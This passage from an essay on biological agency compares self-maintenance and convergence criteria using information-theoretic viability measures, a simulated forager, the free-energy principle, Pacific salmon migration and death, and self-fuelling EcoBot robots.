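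The resulting "ought" means only that the cell's own workings set a standard for its behaviour, and that swimming towards methylaspartate while starving falls short of it. It does not mean that the bacterium has a reason to survive, or that its survival is good. An antibiotic makes things go badly, by this standard, for the bacteria in an infected lung, but the doctor does nothing wrong by prescribing it.

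The self-maintenance criterion requires a standard of success that belongs to the system. A sceptic may say that this weak sense of "ought" means only "needs to, in order to persist". That hardly matters for deciding what counts as an agent, because the need to persist also provides such a standard, as long as the system regulates itself accordingly.

It matters more for Weber and Varela, who claim that organisms are subjects with values. Barrett asks whether the turn to norms brings genuine purpose back into biology or only gives a more sophisticated explanation of why organisms seem purposeful. The bacterium's chemistry supports a standard of success and failure, but it gives no evidence that anything matters to the bacterium in the way that hunger matters to a person. Barrett also asks whether norms that merely prohibit are enough. Adaptivity helps with this question, because it distinguishes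 better from worse conditions as well as ruling out death.

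## A simulated forager: measuring self-maintenance as convergence

A bacterium that swims towards sugar reaches a target and so keeps itself alive. Staying alive may itself be just another target, in which case the self-maintenance criterion would be a special case of the convergence criterion, where the target set contains the states in which the system still exists. If this reduction works, there is only one test for agency, and researchers can measure self-maintenance by disturbing a system and recording how often it survives.

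### The cell as its own thermostat

Maturana and Varela describe an autopoietic machine as a homeostat that holds its own organization constant, which suggests that self-maintenance can be reduced to convergence. They add that "relations-static" would be a better word than "homeostatic", since the machine holds a set of relations constant. A cell can compensate for a certain range of disturbances and disintegrates under any outside it. In Flint's vocabulary, the range looks like a basin of attraction, and the target set contains every arrangement of molecules that has the cell's organization.

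However, these two sets are practically the same. A cell compensating for a disturbance still has its organization, so it is already in the target set. A cell that has lost its organization is dead and does not tend to come back to life. By Flint's definition, continued existence alone is not convergence. He excluded the bottle cap for the same reason, since water outside the bottle does not go in.

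The reduction needs a smaller target within the viability set, such as the states in which a cell has plenty of energy. A hungry bacterium that finds food moves from a wide range of living states into a narrower one. But this movement describes adaptivity, the capacity to correct a drift towards breakdown, and leaves out how the cell makes its parts.

Maturana and Varela also explain that a cell's organization stays constant because its components keep regenerating the relations that produce them. They point out that a crystal's organization stays constant too, but simply because it is static. Checking only whether an organization lasts will not show which of these is the reason.

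### Scoring survival in bits

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a way to measure how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it persist. The measure is meant to apply to any physical system, living or not.

They start with *viability*, a number for how well the system is holding together at some later time. They define it as the negative of the system's entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over its possible states. If p(x) is the probability that the system will be in state x, its viability is

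V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

V is zero when the system is certain to be in one particular state and becomes more negative as the probabilities spread out. V is based on entropy because there are far more ways to be dead than alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to one. To stay alive, a bacterium must remain within a tiny fraction of its possible states.

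Suppose an animal's food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the animal will starve unless it goes to the right one first. We count being alive as one state and being dead as 1,024 equally likely states, for the different ways a body can decay. If the animal remembers where the food is, it is certain to survive, so V is 0.

To find out what this memory is worth, Kolchinsky and Wolpert would scramble it, so that it no longer matches the food's location, and leave everything else as it was. The animal now goes to the right place only half the time. The living state has a probability of 1/2 and each dead state has a probability of 1/2,048:

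V = ½ log₂ ½ + 1,024 × (1/2,048) × log₂(1/2,048) = −0.5 − 5.5 = −6

The memory contains 1 bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and losing it lowers viability by 6 bits. If the animal also remembers whether a certain tree has fallen, which makes no difference to its survival, it has 2 bits of information about its surroundings but only 1 bit of what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call *semantic information*. This is the smallest amount of information that would keep viability at its actual level.

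In their own example, the food is in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and can eat it from an adjacent place. Identifying one place out of five takes about 2.32 bits. But if the food is in any of the three middle places, the agent can eat it immediately and doesn't need to know which one, so the semantic information is only about 1.37 bits.

When its knowledge is scrambled, the agent heads for a place at random. It starves if two conditions are both met: the food is at one of the ends, which happens two times in five, and the agent's destination doesn't bring it close enough, which happens three times in five. About 24% of the scrambled agents therefore die. The model gives death an entropy of 100 bits, so these deaths reduce viability by about 24 bits, and smaller effects lower the total loss to 22.1 bits.

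Viability is only a rough guide to survival. In the example with two places, an inequality that Kolchinsky and Wolpert derive limits the animal's chance of being alive to at most (11 − S)/10, where S is the entropy. When S is 6, the chance is at most one half. When S is 0, the animal may be certain to be alive, but it may also be certain to be dead in one particular way. A system needs low entropy to have a good chance of survival, but low entropy does not guarantee one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this weakness and consider using the probability of being in the viability set instead, but nobody knows exactly which states belong to that set for a real organism.

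### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to a simulated forager and measured viability as the forager's average lifetime instead of its negative entropy.

The forager moves around a square 100 units wide, which contains about 1,000 pieces of food. New pieces appear at random and old ones decay. The forager starts with half a tank of fuel, burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when the tank is empty. It travels 20 units in the time a full tank lasts. It can sense food up to 4 units away and collect anything within 1 unit, and each piece refills a tenth of the tank. When the forager senses food, it turns towards the food and travels in a straight line until it has collected a piece.

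The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding a random error to the direction in which it turned. The noise level, η, ranges from 0 to 1. The error can be up to 180° × η on either side, and each sighting provides log₂(1/η) bits of information about the food's direction. At η = 1, the forager turns in a completely random direction and gets no information.

A straight path passes within 1 unit of food that is 4 units away only if the error is no more than about 14.5°, the angle whose sine is 1/4. The chance of collecting the food therefore depends on the noise as follows:

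| Largest error on either side | Information per sighting | Chance of collecting food sighted 4 units away |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0 bits | 8% |
| 90° | 1 bit | 16% |
| 45° | 2 bits | 32% |
| 22.5° | 3 bits | 64% |
| 14.5° | 3.6 bits | 100% |
| 5.6° | 5 bits | 100% |

Sowinski and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Above 3.6 bits per sighting, extra precision barely changed the average lifetime, because the forager was already collecting everything it aimed at. Below 3.6 bits, which they call the *semantic threshold*, the average lifetime fell sharply. An additional bit extends the average lifetime most near the threshold and very little when the sensor is much better or much worse.

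Foragers above the threshold lived on average for about 750 time steps, or 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. A forager with no information still runs into some food by luck. In the time that a full tank lasts, it sweeps a strip 20 units long and 2 units wide, which contains about four pieces of food, worth 0.4 of a tank. Its average lifetime T, measured in full tanks, is the half tank it starts with plus what it picks up along the way:

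T = 0.5 + 0.4T

This gives a lifetime of about 0.83. The simulations closely matched the general formula behind this calculation.

The threshold depends only on how far the forager can reach compared with how far it can sense. If the forager could collect food from 2 units away instead of 1, it would need only about 2.6 bits. Changing its speed, or how it wandered between sightings, did not move the threshold.

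The experiment shows that researchers can measure how much information a system needs to stay alive, and that the amount can be surprisingly small. But the model includes very little self-maintenance. The forager's sensor and motor never wear out, and it makes none of its own parts. It also steers the same way whether its tank is full or nearly empty, so it has no adaptivity, even though its information can extend its life many times over.

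Sowinski and colleagues call viability endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system itself, while Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function. Each description is partly right. The researchers did not assign a value to food, and the forager's lifetime follows from how it and its surroundings behave. But they chose to measure lifetime, and they wrote the rule that the forager dies when its tank is empty.

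Treating survival as a target also creates a problem. The chance that a forager is still alive falls exponentially at long times, so every forager can postpone running out of fuel but not avoid it, whatever its starting point and however good its sensor. If convergence is the only test and there is no time limit, the forager's target is an empty tank. One solution is Flint's suggestion of judging a system only up to a chosen time. For a real organism, one can also reply that death covers too many physical states to be a small target set.

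### How the measure treats a rock

A rock in a field will probably be in almost the same state next year, so its viability is high. An insect preserved in amber has a higher viability than a living one, because its future state is much easier to predict. Something can therefore score high on viability just by being durable.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid calling the rock an agent by looking at how much its information about its surroundings helps it persist. Rocks swapped between fields are just as likely to be intact a year later. A hurricane moved to another warm sea will be in much the same condition after an hour. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter may starve if moved to an unfamiliar forest, because its memory of the hiding places is now useless. They suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of this semantic information,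 or scores highly on a related measure.

This distinguishes the bird from the rock, but it changes the test. Both continue to exist, but the bird counts as an agent because its survival depends on a correlation between its state and its surroundings. The reduction therefore needs more than a target set of states in which the system exists.

Even this dependence isn't enough to identify agents. Suppose a museum curator keeps iron tools in dry cabinets, because they rust when wet, and timbers from a shipwreck in tanks of water, because they crack when dry. If somebody assigned the objects to cabinets and tanks at random, many of them would fall apart. The match between each object and its surroundings is therefore semantic information by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, although the curator put the objects in the right places.

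A separate measure from Kolchinsky and Wolpert may exclude the museum objects, because it counts only information that the system acquires from its environment over time, not a match that existed at the start. Sowinski and colleagues used a version of this measure for the forager's sensor. A rusting tool responds to damp air, but the response doesn't help preserve the tool.

Another difficulty comes from a variant of the agent with five possible food locations, which always moves away from where it believes the food is. Its knowledge now lowers its viability by 13.7 bits compared with having its information scrambled. Its semantic information is still about 1.37 bits, because the definition counts any information that affects viability, for better or worse. By this measure, the agent that starves itself is as much of an agent as the one that feeds itself. The value of the information is more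 useful here, because it is negative for the first and positive for the second. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which of their measures is best for identifying agents.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* is the most general version of the idea that living things persist by converging. It starts from the observation that a living thing keeps returning to a limited set of states. A person's body temperature, for example, is nearly always within a degree or two of 37 °C.

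Friston describes this in terms of *surprise*, the negative logarithm of a state's probability. A state that a system occupies half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and a state it occupies one thousandth of the time has a surprise of about 10 bits. A system that keeps its average surprise low must therefore spend nearly all its time in relatively few states. Average surprise is entropy, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of entropy as their measure of viability.

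An organism cannot work out its surprise directly, because that would require considering every possible cause of what it senses. *Free energy* is a substitute that depends only on what the organism senses and on its internal state. It is never lower than the surprise, so an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. An organism can lower its free energy by changing its expectations or by acting on the world to make them come true, as when a person who expects to be warm puts on a coat.

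*Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) sets out the two assumptions behind Friston's 2013 extension of the principle to all living things. The first is that the system has a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and outside of the system passes. The second is that the system settles into a *non-equilibrium steady state*, in which matter and energy may keep flowing through it but the probability of finding it in any given state no longer changes. Friston concluded that any such system will appear to maintain itself actively, and claimed that autopoiesis can be derived from this analysis.

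Supporters of the principle disagree about how it relates to the tradition that grew out of autopoiesis. Some claim it absorbs the older theory. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue that the two approaches are compatible, and that the literature has misrepresented some of the principle's central concepts by confusing it with closely related theories.

The principle applies to too many systems. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that pendulums, power grids and candles may also have steady states that someone can describe with probabilities. They argue that such a description does not identify which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints.

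A 1962 argument by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby helps explain why the principle is so general. He proposed letting any large system with fixed laws run until it settled down, then dividing what remained into two parts and calling one the organism and the other the environment. The "organism" would seem remarkably good at surviving disturbances from the "environment". But it might have done nothing to survive, since any arrangement that could not last would already have disappeared.

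Di Paolo and colleagues see a resemblance to Friston's argument. Both leave it unclear whether the boundary between organism and environment is real or drawn by the observer. A system may have many possible Markov blankets, but Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition requires a boundary that the system itself produces.

One way to exclude pendulums and pebbles is to keep the free-energy principle as a general description and require that living things also be precarious and organizationally closed. This is sensible, but it gives up the reduction, because the requirements that distinguish a cell from a pebble would then come from the theory of autonomy.

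### Organisms that change what they need

A tadpole breathes mainly through gills and soon dies out of water. Once it becomes a frog, it has lungs and may drown if it cannot reach the surface. Whether it escapes from a heron can now depend on the strength of its hind legs, which it lacked as a young tadpole. Metamorphosis has changed both the limits of its viability set and the variables that define the set.

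Di Paolo and colleagues argue that the free-energy principle has trouble with changes of this kind. A system in a steady state has probabilities that stay the same over time, whereas a frog does not go back to being a tadpole. On their account, an agent also changes the conditions of its own interaction with the world, which can alter which variables matter and even the laws that describe the system's behaviour. They do not claim to have proved that the principle could never be extended to such cases, and they accept that it can be useful for analysing data.

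In her 2025 book on the principle, *A Drive to Survive*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave also objects to treating organisms as stable systems of this sort. The objection applies even to organisms that don't change as dramatically as a tadpole, because metabolism constantly rebuilds them.

A defender of the principle could reply that a steady state is a good approximation over a short enough period. The tadpole's heartbeat and oxygen use may vary around the same averages all afternoon. Some supporters claim only that a system repeatedly visits a bounded set of states. This is enough for many models of physiology, but it leaves out development, which is a large part of how a frog comes to exist and stay alive. The researcher also has to choose the period over which to treat the state as steady.

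A better reply is that the frog only seems to acquire new variables because the description of the tadpole left them out. The laws of physics do not change during metamorphosis. If the description includes the position of every atom, the animal's whole life is a path through one fixed space of possible states, and its viability set is a region of that space.

This is true, but it makes the target hard to specify. The region has to include tadpoles with gills and frogs with lungs, and exclude almost every other arrangement of the same atoms. In all the included arrangements, the parts maintain one another well enough for the animal to go on living. Defining the target this way relies on the idea of self-maintenance to say what the system is converging on, so the reduction redescribes self-maintenance but does not replace it.

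The objection is weaker against Flint's version of convergence than against Friston's, because Flint's optimizing systems do not have to reach a steady state or return to an earlier state. His tree never becomes a seed again, but it tends towards full size from many starting points. A system can converge on a moving target as long as someone can say where the target is at each stage.

An agent also doesn't have to be able to change its own needs. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat this ability as a separate, stronger property called *open-endedness*, in which a system rebuilds the variables and norms that define its future viability. On their account, a bacterium could be an agent even if its needs never changed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of semantic information has a similar gap. They assume a fixed division between system and environment and leave growing systems for later work.

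### Control without inputs and outputs

Maturana and Varela denied that autopoietic machines have inputs or outputs, so their followers often contrast living things with the feedback devices of cybernetics. Control theory would be a poor model of a system that defines itself if it always needed an observer to label the inputs and outputs. Raginsky (2023) argues in *Biological Autonomy* that it doesn't. He recommends the mathematician Jan Willems's approach, in which control means connecting systems to each other without deciding in advance which variables are inputs.

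In Willems's approach, a system is the set of histories that its variables can follow. The equation for the heated room from earlier allows many histories of temperature and heating, including one in which the heater stays on until the room reaches 35 °C. The thermostat's rule allows only histories in which the heater is on below 20 °C and off above it. Connecting the two leaves the histories that both allow, and in these the room ends up near 20 °C.

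This removes one reason for thinking that the language of control must misdescribe an organism. It therefore helps the reduction, since a cell can be a homeostat without having inputs and outputs. But the connection is symmetrical, because each system restricts the histories of the other. Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of interactional asymmetry requires one system to be the regulator, and the mathematics of connecting the two does not identify either as the regulator.

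An artificial pancreas, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention briefly, shows why it matters which system does the regulating. The device measures the blood sugar of a person with diabetes and delivers insulin when needed. Suppose it works so well that the person's blood sugar returns to the same range, after the same disturbances, as that of someone with a healthy pancreas. Both people then have the same target set and basin of attraction, and the regulation contributes equally to their survival. But a device regulates the first person's blood sugar, while the second person's body regulates its own. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognize this difference, describing the device's measurements as information that the environment has about the person.

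The person with the device is still an agent in many other ways, including in deciding to wear it. But with respect to blood sugar, the person is like the kitten whose mother keeps it warm. A system can converge on its own continued existence because something else keeps bringing it back, but the self-maintenance criterion requires the system to help bring itself back.

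## Pacific salmon: behaviour that ends the organism's life

A Pacific salmon regulates its own behaviour for weeks on its way to spawn, and this behaviour uses up its body and kills it. This is the opposite of the problem posed by an artificial pancreas, which can keep a person alive even though the person isn't doing the regulating.

Pacific salmon hatch in fresh water, and most swim to the ocean, where they feed and grow for a few years. They then return to fresh water to spawn, usually in the stream where they hatched. They spawn only once and die within a few weeks.

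### What the fish stops doing

Sockeye salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water, often months before they spawn, and then live on their own fat and muscle. In *Secondary sexual characters, energy use, senescence, and the cost of reproduction*, Hendry and Berg measured how much of these reserves remained, excluding the ovaries and testes, at three stages in sockeye that spawn in Pick Creek, Alaska, about 98 km from the sea.

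| Stage | Fat | Protein | Energy per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering fresh water | 6.7% | 20.6% | 6.6 kJ |
| Starting to spawn | 1.6% | 18.0% | 4.5 kJ |
| Death | 0.1% | 14.4% | 2.9 kJ |

The fish seem to have used their fat mainly to swim upriver and make eggs. While spawning, they mostly burned protein. In all, reproduction used 74% of the females' energy and 66% of the males', and their journey was fairly short.

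Starvation only partly explains why Pacific salmon die. As a salmon matures, hormones from its ovaries or testes raise its levels of stress hormones such as cortisol. *Reproductive Suicide* (Gems, Kern and colleagues, 2021) explains that these stress hormones release energy for reproduction but also weaken the immune system. The liver, kidneys, heart and gut deteriorate, and the fish dies a week or two after spawning. Castration prevents the whole sequence, and it raised the maximum lifespan from 4.8 to 8.5 years. According to an expert quoted by Bay Nature (2013), maturation turns off many of the activities that keep young salmon healthy, and without them the fish soon "fall apart".

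Morbey, Brassil and Hendry (2005), in *Rapid Senescence in Pacific Salmon*, followed tagged fish in two populations. The daily chance of dying was close to zero when the fish arrived at the spawning grounds, but within several weeks it rose to between 20% and 50%, depending on the year. A fish's chance of surviving another week is about one in five at a steady daily risk of 20%, and less than one in a hundred at 50%.

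### How reliably it gets home

A young salmon learns the smell of its home stream before it leaves, and years later the adult follows that smell upriver. *In and out* (Westley, Dittman and colleagues, 2025) examined Chinook salmon from 19 hatchery populations in the Columbia River basin, some of them more than 800 km from the sea. The hatcheries had put a tiny coded wire in the heads of many of the young fish. Of about 1.07 million salmon recovered between 1993 and 2016, 93% had returned to the river where the hatchery released them, and 6% had gone to a different river. These figures leave out fish that died or were caught on the way, so they measure only how well the survivors find their river.

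Some salmon stray into a river other than their own, and Westley and colleagues note that nobody knows how often they do so because they failed to find home and how often they chose to. Straying can help salmon when their home river has become unsuitable, and it was more common when the water was warm. Salmon are flexible in other ways too. Some shelter in cool side streams during the journey, and some of the early females that Morbey and colleagues observed waited several days before they started nesting.

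Carruth, Jones and Norris (2002), in *Cortisol and Pacific Salmon*, proposed that the rise in cortisol helps the adult recall the smell of its home stream. If so, the same hormone helps the fish return home and contributes to its death. The proposal is still a conjecture, and *Is blood cortisol or vateritic otolith composition associated with natal dispersal*, a study of chum salmon in Alaska, found no link between cortisol and straying.

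### Success that looks like failure

The salmon's behaviour satisfies the convergence criterion. The target set contains the states in which the fish's fertilized eggs are lying in the gravel of a suitable stream, and the basin of attraction includes a large part of the North Pacific. The fish's subsequent death doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter that Flint's square-root program stops running once it has found the answer.

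Death covers too many physical states to be a small target set, even though salmon reach it more reliably than they reach spawning. At Meadow Creek in British Columbia, 17 of the 95 females that Morbey and colleagues tracked died without spawning.

The self-maintenance criterion has more trouble with the salmon's journey to spawn, because the journey kills the fish. The journey is also not an error, unlike the starving bacterium's movement towards a useless chemical. If survival were the standard for salmon too, we would have to count every salmon that spawned as a failure and castrated salmon as successes because they live longer.

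A honeybee's sting raises a similar problem. When a worker stings a mammal, her barbed sting sticks in the skin and tears out of her body as she pulls away, and she soon dies. She can usually sting another insect and survive, so her death is a side effect of how she defends the colony. The salmon's death is less accidental, since its whole body changes in preparation for spawning.

### A system that includes the offspring

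A defender of the self-maintenance criterion could look for a longer-lived system that the salmon's behaviour does maintain. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno developed such an idea in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (2011) to solve a problem about functions. If a part has a function only when it helps to maintain the organization that maintains it, semen doesn't seem to have one, because it helps to create the offspring but doesn't help to maintain the father's body, which produced it. Craig Delancey concluded in 2006 that there must be two kinds of function, one for parts that sustain their owner and another for parts that help to produce a new individual.

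Other theorists had suggested that semen helps to maintain the species, which they treated as a self-maintaining system. Delancey objected that a species has no clear boundary or stable form. Saborido and colleagues agree that this is a problem, and their solution doesn't rely on species.

They start from the fact that an individual also changes constantly. It replaces its molecules, and as an embryo it looks nothing like the adult. If every change made a new system, no system would last long enough to maintain itself. They argue that the stages of a life belong to one system because each passes its organization on to the next through an unbroken material connection. A parent passes its organization on to its offspring in the same way, since the offspring begins as part of its parents' bodies. Parent and offspring together are therefore one self-maintaining organization that outlasts either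 of them, and reproduction is one of the ways it maintains itself.

The salmon fits this argument well. A female that turns her own muscle into eggs seems to be moving material from an old part of a system to a new one, and she dies long before the eggs hatch. The argument can even be stretched to cover the honeybee. A worker develops from an egg the queen laid, so the two belong to one organization, and the worker's sting protects the queen.

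The drawback is that the fish smells the water and chooses the channel, but the self-maintaining system that its behaviour supports is a line of ancestors and descendants. Saborido and colleagues were explaining functions, so they didn't have to decide whether the fish or the line is the agent.

It is also unclear where the larger system ends. Two brothers fighting over a female are both materially continuous with the same mother, so they would be parts of the same organization. If life has a common ancestor, the bear that eats them is part of it too. *Conserving Functions across Generations* usefully limits the system by counting only functional parts as inherited and assigning anything else that stays the same to the environment. This excludes the river, but it doesn't exclude a salmon's brother or the bear.

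Saborido and colleagues write that whether to consider one organism or parent and offspring together is only a matter of "zooming", and depends on what one wants to explain. This is a minor problem for a theory of functions but a serious one for a theory of agency, because Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to define its own individuality, but here the observer chooses where the individual ends.

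### Agents that don't always act for themselves

A simpler reply is that an agent must be a self-maintaining system, but not everything it does has to help maintain it. A salmon spends years building and repairing its own body. Even on the journey upriver, its cells keep replacing their enzymes, and it tries to escape bears. It is therefore an individual in a way that the robot with the vase is not. Similarly, a father who runs into a burning house to save his child endangers himself, but he is certainly acting, and a theory of agency that denied this would be hard to defend.

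On this view, however, self-maintenance can show that something is an agent but not which of its movements are actions. A Parkinson's tremor also occurs in a self-maintaining body. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude it by appealing to the person's own norms, the most basic of which come from the need to survive. If an action doesn't have to serve that need, something else must distinguish the salmon's journey from a tremor.

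Convergence can distinguish the salmon's migration from a tremor, because a salmon swept downstream swims back up, whereas a tremor doesn't correct itself towards any outcome. Self-maintenance would then determine which systems can be agents, and convergence would determine what they are trying to do. This is the most promising of the replies, but it gives up the idea that an agent's goals all come from its need to keep existing.

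It also means that the salmon meets the requirement for agency less and less well as it nears its goal. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service quotes someone who found a fish so decayed that it seemed dead, with an eye and large chunks of flesh missing. When picked up, it released its eggs or sperm over the people holding it. That fish can hardly have been maintaining itself, though it's also doubtful that releasing its eggs or sperm was an action.

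### Habits that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and colleagues had allowed that a network of habits might maintain itself the way a network of chemical reactions does. Di Paolo, Barandiaran and Thomas Buhrmann later developed this idea into a theory of *sensorimotor autonomy*. A sensorimotor pattern is a loop in which what an animal senses affects its movements, which in turn affect what it senses next. Such a pattern can be precarious, because a habit strengthens with practice and fades without it. Habits can also support one another, as drinking coffee and smoking do for many smokers.

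If habits have their own conditions for continuing, they could also have their own norms, and these may conflict with the needs of the body. Smoking another cigarette maintains the habit but damages the smoker's lungs. Self-destructive behaviour would then no longer be a counterexample, since it would be maintaining itself.

Simulated robots have developed habits of this kind. A robot's controller records what it senses and does, and tends to repeat what it did before in similar situations. Each repetition strengthens the record, while unused records fade. But programmers decided what would last and what would decay, as they did with the catalyst in the 1974 model of a cell.

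The theory is of little use for the salmon, which makes its journey home only once and so can't establish a pattern that persists through practice. Some smaller patterns, such as turning to face the current, do recur thousands of times. But their norm would be to keep facing the current, which doesn't explain why the fish looks for one particular stream. The next generation repeats the journey, but the young fish don't sustain the pattern by practising it. Appealing to that repetition means returning to a system that includes the offspring, with all its difficulties.

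Even for smokers, the theory makes it hard to identify the agent, because quitting is a failure by the habit's norm but a success by the body's. The theorists can reply that the agent is the person's whole network of habits. They then have to explain which norm prevails when parts of the network conflict, and the answer can't always be survival if the theory is to allow for self-destructive behaviour.

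### Natural selection as the source of the goal

A rival view is that natural selection gives the salmon its goal. On this view, the journey's purpose is spawning, because earlier salmon that behaved this way left more descendants. This explains why a fatal journey could evolve. A salmon could in principle stay at sea longer and build up enough reserves to spawn and return to the ocean, but as Bay Nature explains, it would then be more likely to die before spawning.

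Selection may even have adjusted how fast the fish deteriorate. Carlson, Hilborn and colleagues (*Predation by Bears Drives Senescence in Natural Populations of Salmon*, 2007) tracked 6,867 tagged sockeye in six Alaskan creeks, where bears killed 4,222 of them. In Hansen Creek, which is about 10 cm deep, bears killed roughly 17% of the newly arrived fish each day. In Pick Creek, which is nearly four times as deep, they killed about 2%, mostly fish that were already weak. Fish that died of deterioration survived an average of 10.7 days in Hansen Creek and 18.5 days in Pick Creek.

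One would expect this pattern from natural selection. A durable body protects a fish where bears catch the weak ones, but it helps little where they take fish that have just arrived. The evidence is limited, since the researchers' best model fits four parameters to data from only six creeks. Still, which fish the bears killed explained the differences better than how many they killed or the water temperature.

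The selection account also provides a standard of failure that doesn't depend on an observer. A salmon that dies without spawning has not done what its behaviour evolved to do. But the same standard applies to its scales and kidneys, which also evolved to do something and are not agents. Philosophers raise a further difficulty by imagining an exact copy of an animal that forms by chance. A copied salmon would follow the scent of the stream and spawn as the original does, but on this account it would have no goal because it has no ancestors.

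Natural selection explains why there are fish that behave like this, but it too fails to explain why the goal belongs to the salmon. As with the tree, a goal that came from natural selection can be the organism's own, but coming from selection isn't enough to make it so.

### Persistence and plasticity

The biologist Daniel McShea identifies goal-directedness by *persistence*, the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, the tendency to find that course from different starting points. A salmon shows persistence when it swims back up after the current has carried it down, and plasticity when it reaches the same river from different parts of the ocean. The copied salmon would show both. Since McShea's account doesn't depend on a system's history, the copy would be goal-directed from its first moment.

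McShea's account is close to the convergence criterion, but it also explains how such behaviour arises. In his view, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it, as a bacterium moves within a food gradient. Near the end of the salmon's journey, the field is the scent of the home stream in the water. This helps explain how a fish can recover from a wrong turn, since the scent is still there to guide it.

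However, McShea's account places the source of the guidance outside the fish. A valley guides a ball in much the same way, and nobody thinks reaching the bottom is the ball's own goal. The account can show that the salmon is directed at an outcome and what directs it, but not whether the goal is the salmon's own.

In the 1970s, Arthur Hasler and his colleagues exposed young coho salmon to traces of morpholine, a synthetic chemical, and later added morpholine to a stream. Most of the exposed fish they recovered as adults had gone to that stream. In Flint's terms, the researchers had retargeted the fish with a small chemical change. They chose the destination, much as an owner chooses where a robot will put a vase, but they did not have to give the fish a reason to travel. That came from the ovaries or testes the fish had grown themselves, whose hormones directed the rest of their bodies to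 the task.

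## Robots that collect energy and replace their parts

A migrating salmon fuels its journey with fat and muscle that it built at sea. Most robots depend on people to charge their batteries and replace their worn parts. Engineers have built some robots that do part of this upkeep themselves, and the results give an idea of how much a machine would have to do to count as an agent under the self-maintenance criterion.

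### A robot that runs on flies

EcoBot-II, a small wheeled robot built in Bristol, ran on dead houseflies. It carried eight *microbial fuel cells*, chambers in which bacteria from sewage sludge digest food and pass electrons to an electrode. The cells slowly charged a bank of capacitors. When the charge reached an upper threshold, the robot rolled a centimetre or two towards a light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. It then stood idle until the cells recharged the capacitors.

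Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues worked out the robot's energy budget in *Energetically autonomous robots* (2006). They burned dried flies and measured about 88 joules per fly, so one fly in each cell supplied 701 joules in total. In a run of 264 hours, the robot used 9.5 joules of this, or 1.35%, to make 150 moves and cover about 2 metres. A 10-watt light bulb uses about as much energy in a second. The paper's abstract reports one cycle of moving, sensing and transmitting about every 14 minutes for 12 days, but 150 moves in 264 hours is only one every hour and three quarters. *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, gives the 14-minute figure for much shorter runs of 50 centimetres.

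People put the flies into EcoBot-II and, for the first five days, also moistened its electrodes by hand. Driving towards the light did not help keep the robot running, because there was no food there and each move used up charge. A hungry bacterium, by contrast, can reach food by swimming.

Stuart Kauffman defines an autonomous agent as a self-reproducing system that can carry out a thermodynamic work cycle. Melhuish and colleagues say their idea of autonomy is similar, but "without the burden of self-reproduction". Leaving out reproduction is reasonable, since autopoiesis does not require it, but they also left out self-production. They count NASA's Mars rover Spirit as self-sustaining because it had solar panels, although it could not make replacement parts for itself.

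The next model did collect its own food. In *EcoBot-III*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) describe a robot that gathered food and water, digested the food and got rid of the waste. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, it moved along a track between a supply of wastewater and a supply of tap water, and pumped digested food to 48 fuel cells. Every 24 hours another pump emptied its gut into a litter tray. This mattered because the first EcoBot had eventually poisoned itself with its by-products. EcoBot-III ran for seven days, until a pump broke and people had to intervene.

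Ieropoulos calls this arrangement artificial symbiosis, since the bacteria power the machine and the machine feeds the bacteria. But only the bacteria depend on the other side for their upkeep. They would starve without the pumps, whereas the pumps would stop without the bacteria but remain intact, and a mechanic could restart them with a battery. The bacteria's electricity runs the pumps but doesn't make or repair them. The arrangement therefore lacks organizational closure, even though the bacteria produce themselves, as they did before they were put in a robot.

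EcoBot-III meets Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of interactional asymmetry, because it drives to its food and so changes what it is in contact with. It also comes closer than the vase robot to having a norm of its own, since it stops if it goes too long without food. But it still exists after it stops, and it also fails the individuality condition, because its mechanical parts do not produce one another.

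### Machines with something to lose

Melhuish and colleagues hoped that later robots would also keep their temperature and acidity within safe limits, for example by moving into the shade on a hot day. One way to get such behaviour is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published a version in which the reward is the amount by which the learner's internal state moves closer to an ideal state. For a robot with battery charge b and temperature h, whose ideal values are b* and h*, the distance from the ideal state could be

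D = √((b − b*)² + (h − h*)²)

and the reward for an action is D before the action minus D after it.

Suppose that the charge is 40 units too low and the temperature 30 units too low, so D is 50. Adding 20 units of charge reduces D to about 36, so the reward is about 14. If the battery is already at its ideal level, adding the same 20 units increases D from 30 to about 36, and the reward is about −6. The learner therefore comes to seek charge when it is low and avoid it when the battery is at its ideal level, much as an animal stops eating when it has had enough.

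However, the ideal values are only numbers in a program, as easy to change as the vase robot's target. If somebody sets b* to zero, the learner will earn reward by draining its battery.

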